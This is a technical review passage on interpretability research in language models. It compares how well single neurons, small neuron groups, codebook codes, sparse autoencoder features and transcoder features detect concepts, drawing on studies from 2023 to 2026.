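Tamkin and colleagues did not measure fluency either. They describe the topics as entering the text in a "largely natural way", but readers can judge this only from a few examples. They acknowledge that the steered children's stories are "often incoherent". One story introduces a big cake that wants to escape and explore the world, then turns to how to use the slide. Some of this incoherence is due to the model's small size, so a fair measure would compare steered and unsteered texts from the same model. Word counts would not detect a loss of fluency. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering*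 similarly warns that steering can change the content of a response while reducing its quality and relevance.

In the abstract of the 2024 conference version, Tamkin and colleagues add that activating codes can also control the gender of the pronouns a model generates, but they give no rates there. Pronouns should be easier to score than topics, because a short list covers nearly all of them and "he" is a clear alternative to "she". If a story about Lily continues with "he", the code may control the pronoun itself, but if the model writes about Timmy instead, the code may represent a male character, which would explain the pronoun.

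### Does steering confirm what a code detects?

The precision test was not about the topic codes. A code that fires on more than half the tokens of a football article must fire on many words such as "the" and "in", so it would score badly against a pattern for the word "football". The codes for years and months fire on particular words, and the preprint reports no interventions on them. Evidence that the model uses its topic codes is therefore only indirect evidence that it uses its year codes.

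Testing a month code in the same way could also mislead. The code fires after the model reads "August", so forcing it on should make the model behave as if it had just read a month. The model might then predict a year or a comma, and a count of month names would wrongly suggest that the code has no effect. For a topic, the difference between what the model has just read and what it predicts next hardly matters, because an article that has mentioned football is likely to mention it again. A test like the TokFSM swap would suit a month code better. The researchers could replace the code at "August" with one for another kind of word and check whether the next-token distribution changes accordingly.

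Steering might also succeed only because a code raises the score of the word "dragon" at every step, without representing dragons in any richer sense. The delay before the topic appears is only weak evidence against this, since a small constant increase would also take many words to have an effect. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers raise the same possibility for sparse autoencoders in *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, but they take early steering results as evidence that features are meaningful steps in a model's computation rather than clusters in the data or directions that act on the output scores. The children's-story model has only one layer, so a code's vector goes through very little further computation before it reaches the output scores.

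### Adding a code and zeroing a neuron

Researchers often test a single neuron by setting it to zero, rather than steering with it, and checking whether the model's predictions get worse on text that contains the concept. Gurnee and colleagues did this with neurons that respond to the context of a passage. Zeroing tests whether the model needs the unit, while steering shows whether the unit is enough to produce an effect.

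Steering, which forces a code on, and removing the code can give different answers. If two codes both carry the topic of football, forcing either one on may change the text, while removing either one changes little because the other remains. Swapping codes in one MLP layer of the TokFSM network had only a small effect, which suggests this sort of redundancy. A researcher who had zeroed only that layer's code might have concluded that the network did not use it. Steering can instead overstate a unit's role, because a strong enough push can produce an effect through a unit that plays little part in the model's normal behaviour.

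Swapping does some of both, because it removes the old code and adds a new one. This makes the TokFSM result the stronger of the two. The missing test for the topic codes is to switch them off while the model processes or generates text about football and see whether its predictions get worse. This should be easy to run, because the documentation for the researchers' software, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, describes a function that disables chosen codes. Disabling a code is in one way less artificial than zeroing a neuron. Most codes already contribute nothing at most tokens, but zero may be an unusual value for a neuron, especially if it is an output coordinate.

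The researchers also did not steer with neurons. They could have held the best football neuron at its usual value in football articles and counted the same words. The interventions therefore show that a model can use its codes, but not that it relies on codes more than it would on neurons.

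## What can one neuron, or a few together, detect?

Tamkin and colleagues compared each code with one neuron at a time, which misses any concept that several neurons represent jointly. A k-sparse probe can find such concepts because it combines up to *k* neurons. Comparing *k* = 1 with larger values shows how much a few more neurons improve on the best single one. Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to neurons in the strict sense in 2023, the same year as the codebook preprint. Researchers still use it, but studies from 2026 give small groups of neurons a larger role than was usual in 2023.

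### How a k-sparse probe works

Gurnee and colleagues probed seven models in the Pythia family, ranging in size from 70 million parameters (12,288 neurons) to 6.9 billion parameters (524,288 neurons). They labelled over 100 concepts in ten categories: natural languages, programming languages, the source of a document, parts of speech, grammatical relations, word forms such as the past tense, spelling features such as capital letters, compound words, elements of LaTeX documents, and facts about people.

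For one concept and one layer, a probe with three neurons computes

$$s = w_1 n_1 + w_2 n_2 + w_3 n_3 + b$$

and answers "yes" when $s$ is above zero. Fitting the weights is easy, but choosing the neurons is harder. A layer of the 410-million-parameter model has 4,096 neurons, which can form about 11.4 billion sets of three. The quickest shortcut takes each neuron's average value on positive examples, subtracts its average on negative ones, and keeps the *k* neurons with the largest differences. Another trains a classifier on many neurons at once, with a penalty that pushes weights toward zero, and keeps the neurons with the largest weights. A slower method searches for the provably best set, though it often reached its one-minute limit first. In each case, the researchers then trained a new probe on the chosen neurons and measured its F1 on examples it had not seen.

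The table gives the average F1 over all models and concepts, using the best layer for each:

| How the neurons were chosen | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Difference of averages | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| Penalized classifier | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53 |

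One well-chosen neuron provides most of the detection performance, and adding seven more raises the score by 6 to 9 points. The difference-of-averages method ranks each neuron separately, so it can choose several that carry the same information. A penalized classifier considers the neurons together, which is probably why it performs slightly worse with one neuron but better with eight.

Eight random neurons score 0.755, so a fairly good score from a few neurons is weak evidence that those neurons are special. (The random ones probably came from a shortlist of 1,024 neurons whose averages already differed between positive and negative examples.) The scores also depend on the share of positive examples, which ranged from 11% to 50% in the data. A probe with 83% precision and 83% recall when a fifth of the examples are positive has a false-positive rate of about 4%. At that rate, its precision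 would be about 2% in text where the concept occurs once per thousand tokens.

Some concepts had no good sparse probe. Probes for prefixes and suffixes did poorly, perhaps because a token's initial vector already contains its spelling and no neuron needs to compute it. The probe for false factual statements kept improving until it used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe detected unexpected completions rather than false ones.

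On average, concepts could be detected with fewer neurons in larger models. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with few neurons, but detection of compound words and parts of speech changed little. A larger model can also split a concept among several neurons. For example, it might replace one neuron for words in capitals with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and emphasis in online posts. A probe for words in capitals would then need more neurons, because each one would detect only some of those words.

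*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) applies this method to BERT, an older language model, to look for signs of machine-written text. For each of six text generators, it found 45 to 62 coordinates, out of 9,216, that were selected consistently. A probe using only those coordinates was right 86.5% to 97.2% of the time. The study calls the coordinates neurons, but strictly they are entries in the vector BERT computes for a special token that summarizes the text. Random neurons can also do well, so this accuracy alone doesn't show that each coordinate has its own meaning.

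### Three neurons for "social security"

To study compound words, Gurnee and colleagues started with the thousand most common two-word sequences in part of the Pile, a large text collection. They removed those in which one word largely predicts the other, then chose 21 whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "prime factors" and "side effects". For each phrase, they used 2,000 passages that end with it and 8,000 that end with a near miss. The single neurons that distinguished the two sets almost perfectly also fire on unrelated phrases in ordinary text.

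One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors" in the probing data. But in ten billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who looked at only the probing data or only those 20 examples would miss part of what the neuron responds to.

Neurons like this can still detect a phrase reliably if several of them respond to it and their other meanings differ. Suppose three neurons have these values on the last word of each phrase:

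| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| prime factors | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| credit card | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| side effects | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| national security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each neuron responds more strongly to some other phrase than to "social security", so no threshold on a single neuron can isolate "social security". A threshold of 10 on the sum of the neurons' responses separates it from the other phrases.

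The advantage grows quickly with the number of phrases. Suppose there are a million phrases and each neuron responds to a random 1% of them, always with a value of 4. One neuron responds to about 10,000 phrases, and two given neurons share about 100. Reaching a threshold of 10 takes all three neurons, and only about one unrelated phrase activates all of them. Real neurons' values vary, however, and if A and B both had a value of 6 on some other phrase, their sum would pass the threshold without the third neuron. The method therefore works best when the neurons overlap only on the phrase they are meant to detect.

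It also helps that two of these phrases can't end at the same token. If "prime factors" and "credit card" could occur together and their effects added up, the sum would be 14, and the detector would falsely detect "social security". Gurnee and colleagues argue that phrases are unusually well suited to superposition because they can't occur together in this way.

They also give an exact construction for features that never occur together. Place $n$ features at equal angles on a circle of radius $\alpha$, and read each one by taking the dot product with its direction, adding a bias $b$ and applying a ReLU. This recovers every feature perfectly if

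$$\alpha^2\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2 \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

With five features, $\alpha^2$ is 1.45 and $b$ is −0.45. The active feature gives 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, its neighbours give exactly 0, and the others are negative before the ReLU. With 100 features, $\alpha^2$ is about 507 and $b$ about −506. Two dimensions can hold any number of such features, but more features require larger weights and more negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found large weights combined with negative biases mainly in early layers. They treat this finding as suggestive because the construction describes how features might share the residual stream, not neurons.

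In the real model, the sum of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. The researchers show examples of superposition for all 21 phrases in the one-billion-parameter model. These sums are a natural alternative to codes, because they too can detect concepts that no single neuron detects. The results show that a few neurons together contain the information, but they don't show that later layers add up those particular neurons.

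Still, Gurnee and colleagues found that the 50 best neurons in a layer had higher F1 scores on compound words than the 50 best of many random weighted combinations of neurons. This supports the idea that strict neurons are better candidates than the output coordinates that Tamkin and colleagues probably searched. The test used only near misses as negatives, so it is weaker evidence of how neurons and random combinations would compare on ordinary text.

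### Neurons for French, Go and patents

A concept that stays present through a whole passage overlaps with many others, which makes it less suitable for superposition. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expected important contexts to have dedicated neurons. They trained probes on each neuron's average value over a passage, then checked its value at every token. They found neurons that fired almost exclusively in French text, in code written in the Go programming language, or in US patent documents. The word "return" occurs in many programming languages, but the Go neuron fired on it only in Go. This suggests that such neurons help the model distinguish different uses of the same token.

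To find out whether the models used these neurons, the researchers set them to zero one at a time. Zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on other text hardly changed in either model. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, so it may have others that can identify French when one is missing, but zeroing one neuron at a time can't show whether it does.

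Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons seemingly monosemantic and say that proving monosemanticity is extremely difficult. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't fire in comments. These exceptions fit the neurons' apparent meanings, but they leave unclear exactly what counts as French or as code. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that a sample of text would never include it.

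In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) tracked a German-detecting neuron in the smallest Pythia model throughout training. It eventually distinguished German from English tokens with an F1 of 0.97. In the finished model, replacing its activation with its average on English text raised the loss on German by over 10%. Some of this effect was direct, because the neuron makes common German tokens more likely. The rest came through neurons in later layers, some of which promote the next token of common German sequences only when the German neuron is active.

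The German neuron became a good detector well before the model relied on it. Its F1 had reached 0.9 by the 13th saved copy of the model, but at the 20th, removing its information raised the loss on German by only 0.4%. At some point in training, 229 neurons detected German with an F1 of at least 0.85. Most had no noticeable effect on the loss when removed, and many soon stopped detecting German. A neuron or code that detects years with excellent precision could be equally unimportant to the model.

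The number of neurons involved in a task can also change during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) looks for the smallest set of neurons that is at least 50% necessary and sufficient for subject-verb agreement. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, this set shrank from 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 of those same neurons at step 18,000. The paper concludes that such sets shrink as training continues, but this one had grown back to 41 neurons at step 50,000, including 20 of the 21 from step 18,000.

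### Superposition or composition?

When a single neuron detects a concept badly but several together detect it well, the concept may be in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues point out that it may also be a combination of simpler concepts, each with its own neuron.

Being an athlete, for example, might be a union of five concepts: playing association football, American football, baseball, basketball or ice hockey. If the five kinds of athlete are equally common and each has a perfect neuron, the neuron for baseball players detects athletes with 100% precision but only 20% recall, for an F1 of 0.33. The sum of all five neurons detects athletes perfectly, so F1 rises from 0.33 to 1 as *k* goes from 1 to 5, even though no neuron is polysemantic.

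A concept can also be an intersection of other concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A model could represent a living female footballer by activating those two neurons together with one for football. If half of all footballers in a text are women, and half of each sex are alive, the football neuron alone detects living female footballers with 100% recall but only 25% precision. If each neuron is either 0 or 1, a threshold of 2.5 on the sum of the three identifies the concept perfectly, by the same arithmetic as for "social security".

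One can recognize a union by checking which neurons fire together. Only one sport neuron fires for each athlete, whereas all three "social security" neurons fire on the phrase. This check doesn't distinguish an intersection from superposition, because all the neurons fire at once in both. The next step would be to examine what each neuron does elsewhere, since a neuron in an intersection has one plain meaning, such as being alive, while a neuron in superposition also fires on unrelated things.

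Deciding what is unrelated takes some judgement. When the researchers calculated the athlete neurons' average value on each token, they found that most responded to anything about their sport, including the names of players. The hockey neuron also seemed to respond to Canada. Since hockey and Canada are connected, one could call this neuron polysemantic or say that it has a single broad meaning. According to Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, an essay by Nick Cammarata (2026) proposes that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalizing across related patterns. "Prime factors" and a fragment of a German word are hard to explain this way, unless they share something less obvious than their meaning.

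### What a neuron's mistakes suggest

A neuron with high recall but low precision may respond to a broader concept than its label names, or to several unrelated concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found both kinds. Their title neuron also fires on section titles, so it seems to represent headings in general. No broader description seems to cover everything their compound-word neurons fire on. The two kinds of neuron can have the same precision, so telling them apart requires reading their false positives.

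High precision with low recall suggests instead that a neuron detects something narrower than the concept being probed. In the largest Pythia model, a neuron found by probing for verbs fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or certain participles.

Both readings depend on the threshold, since the same neuron can have high precision at one threshold and high recall at another. Gurnee and colleagues trained their probes with class weights that give positive examples as much total influence as negative ones, which favours recall over precision when positives are in the minority. They note that all the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision and that this is consistent with superposition, but the weighting could explain part of the pattern. A neuron's precision over a range of thresholds would be better evidence than its precision and recall at a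 single threshold.

### Finding groups without choosing the concept first

A probe can find neurons only for concepts that someone has thought to label. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for neurons that tend to be active together and then work out what they have in common. They record a layer's neurons on many tokens in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as a product:

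$$A \approx ZY$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, which assigns a weight to every neuron, and $Y$ gives the strength of each feature at each token. A small case with three neurons, three tokens and two features shows how this works:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&3&2\\2&0&1\\0&3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first feature uses neurons 1 and 2, and the second uses neurons 1 and 3. The first token has only the first feature, the second token has only the second feature, and the third token has both. Strengths in $Y$ can't be negative, so features can only add to one another. Weights in $Z$ can have either sign. This method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorization.

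They also set all but the largest 1% of each feature's weights to zero. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so a feature can still use about 143 of them, many more than the three for "social security".

To test a feature, GPT-4o-mini described what its strongest tokens had in common, then wrote five sentences that express the concept and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the feature and the activations at any token. They averaged these values over each set of sentences and calculated

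$$S_{CD} = \log\frac{\bar{a}_{\text{activating}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{neutral}}}$$

A positive score means the feature matches the concept's sentences better than the neutral ones. More than 75% of features had positive scores across the layers and models tested. In six layers of the Llama model, the average score ranged from 0.48 to 2.99. With natural logarithms, these correspond to ratios of about 1.6 and 20.

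Factorization's scores were generally similar to or better than those of published sparse autoencoders trained on far more data. They were clearly better than those of autoencoders that the researchers trained themselves with the same number of features and the same data. But that dataset had only 200 sentences, and Shafran and colleagues say that training autoencoders on so little data was unstable. The comparison therefore mainly shows that factorization works well with little data, and is weaker evidence about which method would do better with a lot.

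The score is also a weak test of detection. Average similarities of 0.02 and 0.001 give a score of 3.0, while 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.69, so a feature that barely responds to its concept can get the higher score. The neutral sentences were meant to be on a completely unrelated topic, so they don't test whether a feature also responds to similar concepts. A feature that responds to every use of "security" could pass as a detector of "social security". Each method was also tested on descriptions of its own features rather than on a shared list of concepts.

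In the most informative result, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large raised the scores for all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying Sunday's own neurons raised the score for "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other six. The same was broadly true of the other days, though Tuesday's neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5. A core neuron would be a poor detector of Sunday because it also responds to the other six days, but it has a sensible meaning, days of the week in general. The features for the days seem to combine a general part and a specific part, rather than being unrelated features that happen to share neurons.

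Shilov and colleagues searched for groups of neurons by their effects instead. For ten million prompts, they estimated which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B most influenced the next token, then grouped neurons that were among the most influential together unusually often. They tested each group on new prompts by removing it, and by keeping it while removing nearly all other neurons in the same layers. They measured the change in the model's prediction with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the prediction stays the same.

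A group of six neurons in six layers makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing the group changed predictions by a median of 4.99. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers (these six and four that are important on many kinds of prompt) changed predictions by just 0.053. Another group of nine neurons detects the plural ending -s. Removing this group made the model predict "leaders" instead of "are" after "some NGOs", as if the noun had been singular.

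The "an" group also shows why zeroing a single neuron can be misleading. With the other neurons in those layers already removed, removing any one of the six left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six in place. Removing all six raised it to 4.56. If the French neurons in the largest Pythia model are similarly redundant, the 0.2% effect of zeroing one greatly understates their combined importance. A group that copies names from earlier in the text is less redundant, since removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

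These results fit with those of Arora and colleagues, who found that about 100 neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement and that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. The newer work suggests that small groups of ordinary neurons are adequate units for at least some computations, although in 2023 polysemantic neurons seemed a good reason to replace neurons with learned features.

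It is still uncertain how many behaviours depend on small groups of neurons. Groups of up to 128 neurons passed Shilov and colleagues' tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Their method uses only the last token of each prompt, so it misses groups that work across several positions, and it finds common behaviours more easily than rare ones. The remaining prompts may depend on groups the method missed, or on computations spread over too many neurons to count as a small group.

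## Do continuous learned features detect concepts better than neurons?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders also combine neurons, but they learn thousands of features from unlabelled text instead of starting from a concept. A researcher can then test any of these features as a ready-made detector. Unlike codes, the features vary in strength and describe the original model rather than a retrained one. In 2023 such features looked far better than neurons. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find much smaller differences on broad concepts, though learned features still do better on specific word pairs.

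### Graded features from an unchanged network

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. If $x$ is the vector of neuron activations at one token, the autoencoder computes a list of feature strengths $f$ and uses it to rebuild $x$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

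Each row of $W_e$ is a direction that detects one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the vector that the feature contributes to the output. Training minimizes

$$|x - \hat{x}|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The penalty increases the training loss whenever a feature is active, so training leaves most features at zero on any given token. The autoencoder can therefore have many more features than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried between 512 and 131,072 features, and mainly studied a set of 4,096.

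A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give it the MLP block's input $x$ and train it to produce the block's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = |\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

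Unlike an autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations at one point in a model, a transcoder approximates the computation between two points. Its features are therefore easy to compare with neurons, since both take their input from the residual stream and add a vector to it. An MLP block is in effect a transcoder with fewer units, many more of which are active at once.

The weights can also show what a transcoder feature detects. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how much each token's initial vector would directly increase its activation. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects Polish and similar surnames.

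Suppose a feature has the detecting direction (0.8, 0.6) and a bias of −1. Its strength is 2.4 + 1.2 − 1 = 2.6 on the activation (3, 2) and 6.2 on (6, 4), whereas a codebook would give the same output for both.

Autoencoders lose information too. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' values with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that its MLP block provides. With 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. The missing information matters less for detection than it would in a codebook model, because the language model can keep running on its original activations while the autoencoder only reads them.

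A good detector may still be weak evidence of what the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled their transformer's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of its features fired on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". An autoencoder can therefore pass a test based on one fixed word even when the network has learned nothing. Concepts that depend on context provide better evidence, and Bricken and colleagues could not interpret the shuffled model's more complicated features.

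They also found that neurons could still be polysemantic in models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time, which is a reason to doubt that on-off selection is enough to give each neuron a single meaning. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The same could happen in a codebook with too few codes for what its layer has to distinguish, though 10,000 codes make this less likely.

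### Arabic, DNA and other strings

To test individual features, Bricken and colleagues chose four contexts that a program can recognize from the characters alone: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences, and base64, which writes binary data as letters and digits. For each context they calculated a score, or proxy, for a string $s$:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

A string gets a score of 6.9 if it is a thousand times as likely in DNA as in text generally, and any score above zero favours DNA. The score is similar to a pattern label, but it is graded. The researchers compared each feature with its proxy, then looked for the neuron whose activity correlated most with the feature's over about 40 million examples.

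| Context | Correlation of feature with proxy | What the most similar neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | a mixture of non-English languages |
| DNA | 0.80 | mostly other text, with a small share of DNA |
| Base64 | 0.38 | base64, code, HTML labels, parts of web addresses |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | the same mixture of languages as for Arabic |

Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires. This precision rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The correlation between two rare on-off signals is roughly the square root of the product of precision and recall. If the feature were only on or off, a precision of 81% and a recall of 68% would therefore give a correlation of about 0.74, the value in the table.

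Some misses occur because a different feature fires instead. The Arabic feature did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the definite article, but another Arabic-script feature fired on all five. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character in two, the main Arabic feature fires only on the last part. The proxies are also sometimes wrong. In nearly all the displayed cases where the DNA feature and its proxy disagreed, the text was DNA that the proxy had missed, for example because of a space in "TGG AGT". The base64 proxy also matches hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature.

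This comparison improves on the codebook one in an important way by using neurons in the strict sense, but it is less exact. Bricken and colleagues chose each neuron for its similarity to the feature rather than for how well it detects the concept, and did not report its precision at the feature's recall. They separately searched for neurons with Arabic among their 20 strongest examples and found only one, with a single Arabic example. They say they chose the four contexts because these are easy to score. A one-layer model with 512 neurons is also a hard case for neurons, since it has few to devote to individual languages.

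In their wider survey, one of the researchers scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of each unit's activity, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning when only its strongest examples are shown. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Claude, Anthropic's language model, also predicted activity from written descriptions better for features than for neurons.

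### Neurons as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) applied a standard set of tests for autoencoders to ordinary neurons. "Key-value memories" refers to a view of the MLP block in which each neuron detects a pattern in the input and then adds a fixed vector to the output. The paper also tested a version that keeps only the ten largest neuron activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. The table shows two of the measures for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. "Probing" is the accuracy of classifiers trained on a few units, and "description" is how well a language model can predict a unit's firings from a summary of what it fires on.

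| Units | Probing | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.846 | 0.782 |
| Transcoder | 0.854 | 0.790 |
| Neurons | 0.827 | 0.710 |
| Neurons, ten largest only | 0.768 | 0.772 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.798 | 0.679 |

The learned features do slightly better on both measures, and the pattern is similar in Llama 3.1 8B. The differences are much smaller than the 2023 survey suggests. But the random network's probing score is only three points below the trained neurons' score, so this test doesn't distinguish strongly between good and bad units. Features do better at separating two attributes that often occur together, such as gender and profession, though Ye and colleagues call those scores highly unstable. Neurons do better on a test of whether a simple concept, such as words starting with S, gets split across several units.

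One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind by the ten texts that activated each unit most, and found a clear pattern in 14 neurons, 15 autoencoder features and 27 transcoder features. Many of the extra transcoder features responded to surface patterns such as a particular word or punctuation mark. The counts for concepts that span several tokens were closer, at 8, 9 and 11. The samples are small, and showing only the strongest examples favours neurons, as Bricken and colleagues had warned.

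Arora and colleagues compared neurons and autoencoder features by what they control rather than by what they detect. Their test is whether a language model prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". Let $m$ be the difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect verb forms. For a chosen set of units $C$, they fix all other units of that kind at their average values and calculate

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

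where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ means that every unit is fixed at its average. If the difference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with everything fixed and 3.6 with only the chosen set active, faithfulness is 0.9.

Arora and colleagues found that neurons did as well as autoencoder features only after two changes. Earlier comparisons, apparently including the codebook comparison, had treated the MLP block's output coordinates as neurons. Switching to neurons in the strict sense closed most of the gap, and a better method of estimating each unit's influence closed the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons give nearly perfect faithfulness, and about 100 are enough to control the choice of verb.

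The test doesn't measure what these neurons respond to elsewhere, so it doesn't show that any of them detects plural nouns precisely. The test sentences also come from four simple templates. Still, the study shows that the choice of baseline can account for much of an apparent advantage over neurons.

### Splitting neurons by sign and keeping the largest

The most detailed comparison of neurons with transcoders is *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), a preprint by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme. They first convert neurons into something more like transcoder features.

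The models they study have gated MLP blocks, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$$

The output of the nonlinearity $\sigma$ is never far below zero, but $u$ can have either sign, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. If $g$ and $u$ are both 3, the activation is about 9. If $g$ is 3 and $u$ is −3, it is about −9. If $g$ is −3, the activation is close to zero for either value of $u$.

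The two signs respond to different inputs. When $g$ is large and positive, the activation is approximately

$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\big]$$

The neuron's activation is therefore most positive when the input lies along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$, and most negative when it lies along $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{up}}$, where $g$ is positive and $u$ is negative. The two weight vectors are nearly at right angles and often similar in length, so these two directions are also nearly at right angles, and inputs that match one need not resemble inputs that match the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign. A neuron that is positive for French and negative for legal text would look polysemantic to someone who ignored the sign, but each sign would have one meaning.

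The second step is top-k thresholding. At each token, the researchers keep the *k* largest split activations and set the rest to zero. One layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, which give 20,480 split activations, so keeping 64 leaves about 0.3% of the split activations. A fixed threshold would not work equally well across layers. In Qwen 3 models, for example, the threshold implied by top-k grows about tenfold from early to late layers.

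The discarded activations are individually small but matter together. In Gemma 3 4B, thresholding the block gave a larger squared error than always predicting the block's average output would. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a single linear map to correct the output in each layer. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than they did with transcoders, though the transcoders still reproduced the block's output better. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because training the linear map directly rewarded matching the original predictions, while the standard transcoder loss rewards only matching the block's output.

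### Broad concepts: 113 classification tasks

The probing tasks are 113 yes-or-no questions about short and long texts, collected by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The questions include whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether an address is in Manhattan, whether a tweet is happy, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. The researchers trained each classifier on the model's activity at the last token of the text.

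Their own comparison tested whether classifiers built on autoencoder features add anything to ordinary classifiers trained on the whole activation vector, and did not include single neurons. For each task they chose the method that did best on validation data, first without and then with autoencoder features among the options. In Gemma-2-9B, the autoencoder features were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered average AUC on the test data. The features did not help when there was little training data, when one answer was rare, or when some labels were wrong. A classifier on the whole vector is therefore generally the better detector if labelled examples are available, and learned features are useful mainly because they are available before anyone has labels.

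One task, detecting whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room", closely resembles the compound-word tests. One of the autoencoder features selected for it responds to mentions of living rooms. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested classifiers for this task on sentences in other languages. A classifier that used only the feature ranked most relevant had an AUC 0.024 higher than one that used eight features, including one described as responding to materials for scientific experiments. Adding features can therefore make a detector less reliable outside its training data.

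Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the 113 tasks on eight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. For each task, they picked the unit whose average activation differed most between positive and negative training examples, and trained a classifier on that unit alone. The best single neuron matched or beat the best single transcoder feature on average in every model. The margin in AUC ranged from 0.011 in Llama 3.1 8B (0.856 against 0.845) to 0.071 in Gemma 2 2B (0.851 against 0.780). With 16 units per classifier, the margins were smaller, but neurons still scored higher. Neurons did this well even though there were fewer of them to choose from, and so less chance that one would match a task by luck. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder has about 13 times as many features per layer as there are split neurons.

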